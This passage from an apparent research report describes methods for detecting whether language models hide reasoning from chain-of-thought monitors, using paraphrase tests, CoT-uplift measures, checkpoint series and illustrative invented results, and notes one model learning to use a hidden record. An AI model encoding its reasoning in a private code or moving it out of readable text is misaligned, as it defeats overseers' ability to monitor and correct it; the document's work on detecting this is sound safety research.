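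The experimenter needs to check that the pressure worked. If a length penalty left the chains as long as before, it was too weak to test the effect of pressure. If the chains shrank and accuracy dropped sharply, this suggests that the model needed the steps it lost and found no other way to do them, which is good evidence that it couldn't encode them. If the chains shrank but accuracy held up, the model may only have cut unnecessary words, or it may have moved steps into its activations or into a content-level code. Measuring no-CoT accuracy before and after the penalty would help to distinguish these possibilities.

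The two Qwen models had the same reward, but only the larger one learned to use the hidden record. A null result from a small model, even one trained under pressure, therefore doesn't show that a large model would also produce one.

### When to repeat the test

A laboratory can't run a full set of controls after every training step, but some changes undermine the earlier result enough to justify a new test:

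- The developer tightens a length penalty, or lets anything that affects the reward read the chain, including by mistake.
- The model has had much more reinforcement learning than the last one tested, or has learned from a new source of model-written text.
- The architecture or the base model has changed.
- Controllability or no-CoT accuracy has risen, or people find the chains harder to read.

Controllability is a convenient trigger because it is easy to measure. OpenAI calls controllability evaluations an early warning sign, and said in March that it would report the results in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. An earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and recommended that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on.

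GPT-6 Astra would have met several of these conditions. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that monitorability decreased, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI's statements play down the size of the decrease. A null result on one of Astra's predecessors would be a poor substitute for testing Astra itself.

Training intended to make chains more informative is also a reason to repeat the test. Bakker and Anwar propose a training stage that rewards a model when its chain carries information about its final output. This stage improved monitorability in all three kinds of degraded model and needed no monitor during training. But information in this mathematical sense doesn't have to be readable, since a chain written in a private code can also predict the output. Monitors did better after the training, which is evidence that the models didn't develop such a code, and a paraphrase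 test would provide a further check.

### What a series of checkpoints would show

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so an experimenter can run the same test on several of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examines how monitorability in general changes with reinforcement learning and pretraining. For a paraphrase test, the experimenter would record at each checkpoint both the fall in accuracy after rewording and the CoT uplift. These invented results, in percentage points, show why both are necessary.

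| What happens during training | Fall after rewording: early, middle, late | CoT uplift: early, middle, late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The paraphraser does a little ordinary damage | 1, 1, 1 | 40, 45, 50 |
| A surface code develops gradually | 1, 3, 6 | 40, 45, 50 |
| A penalty added after the middle checkpoint produces a code | 1, 1, 6 | 40, 45, 50 |
| Reasoning moves into the activations | 1, 1, 1 | 50, 35, 15 |

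The first and last rows have the same paraphrase results, and only the uplift shows that the text has become less important. A single test at the end would find the same 6-point fall in the second and third rows, but the series also shows when the fall began. This gives the developer some idea of what caused it and which checkpoint to return to.

Testing a series of checkpoints also helps to separate a code from ordinary damage, because a clumsy paraphraser should do harm from the first checkpoint onward. However, comparing two checkpoints is less precise than running a single test. With 1,500 paired questions and a 10% flip rate, one test can detect a fall of 2.3 points, but a comparison of the first and last checkpoints can detect only a change of about 3.2 points or more. Testing ten evenly spaced checkpoints lowers that threshold to about 2.3 points if the effect grows steadily and the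 errors are independent. In the retraining design, ten checkpoints would require at least twenty training runs, so most laboratories would have to reword the model's own reasoning instead.

Even if paraphrasing lowers accuracy more as training continues, that doesn't prove the model is using a code. Its chains may become denser, as Anthropic observed in its newer models, and a paraphraser that handled the early chains well may start to garble the later ones. To find out whether a particular penalty is responsible, the experimenter can train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without, and test both at each stage. If the chains become equally dense in both copies but paraphrasing lowers accuracy only in the penalized one, a code becomes a much more likely explanation.
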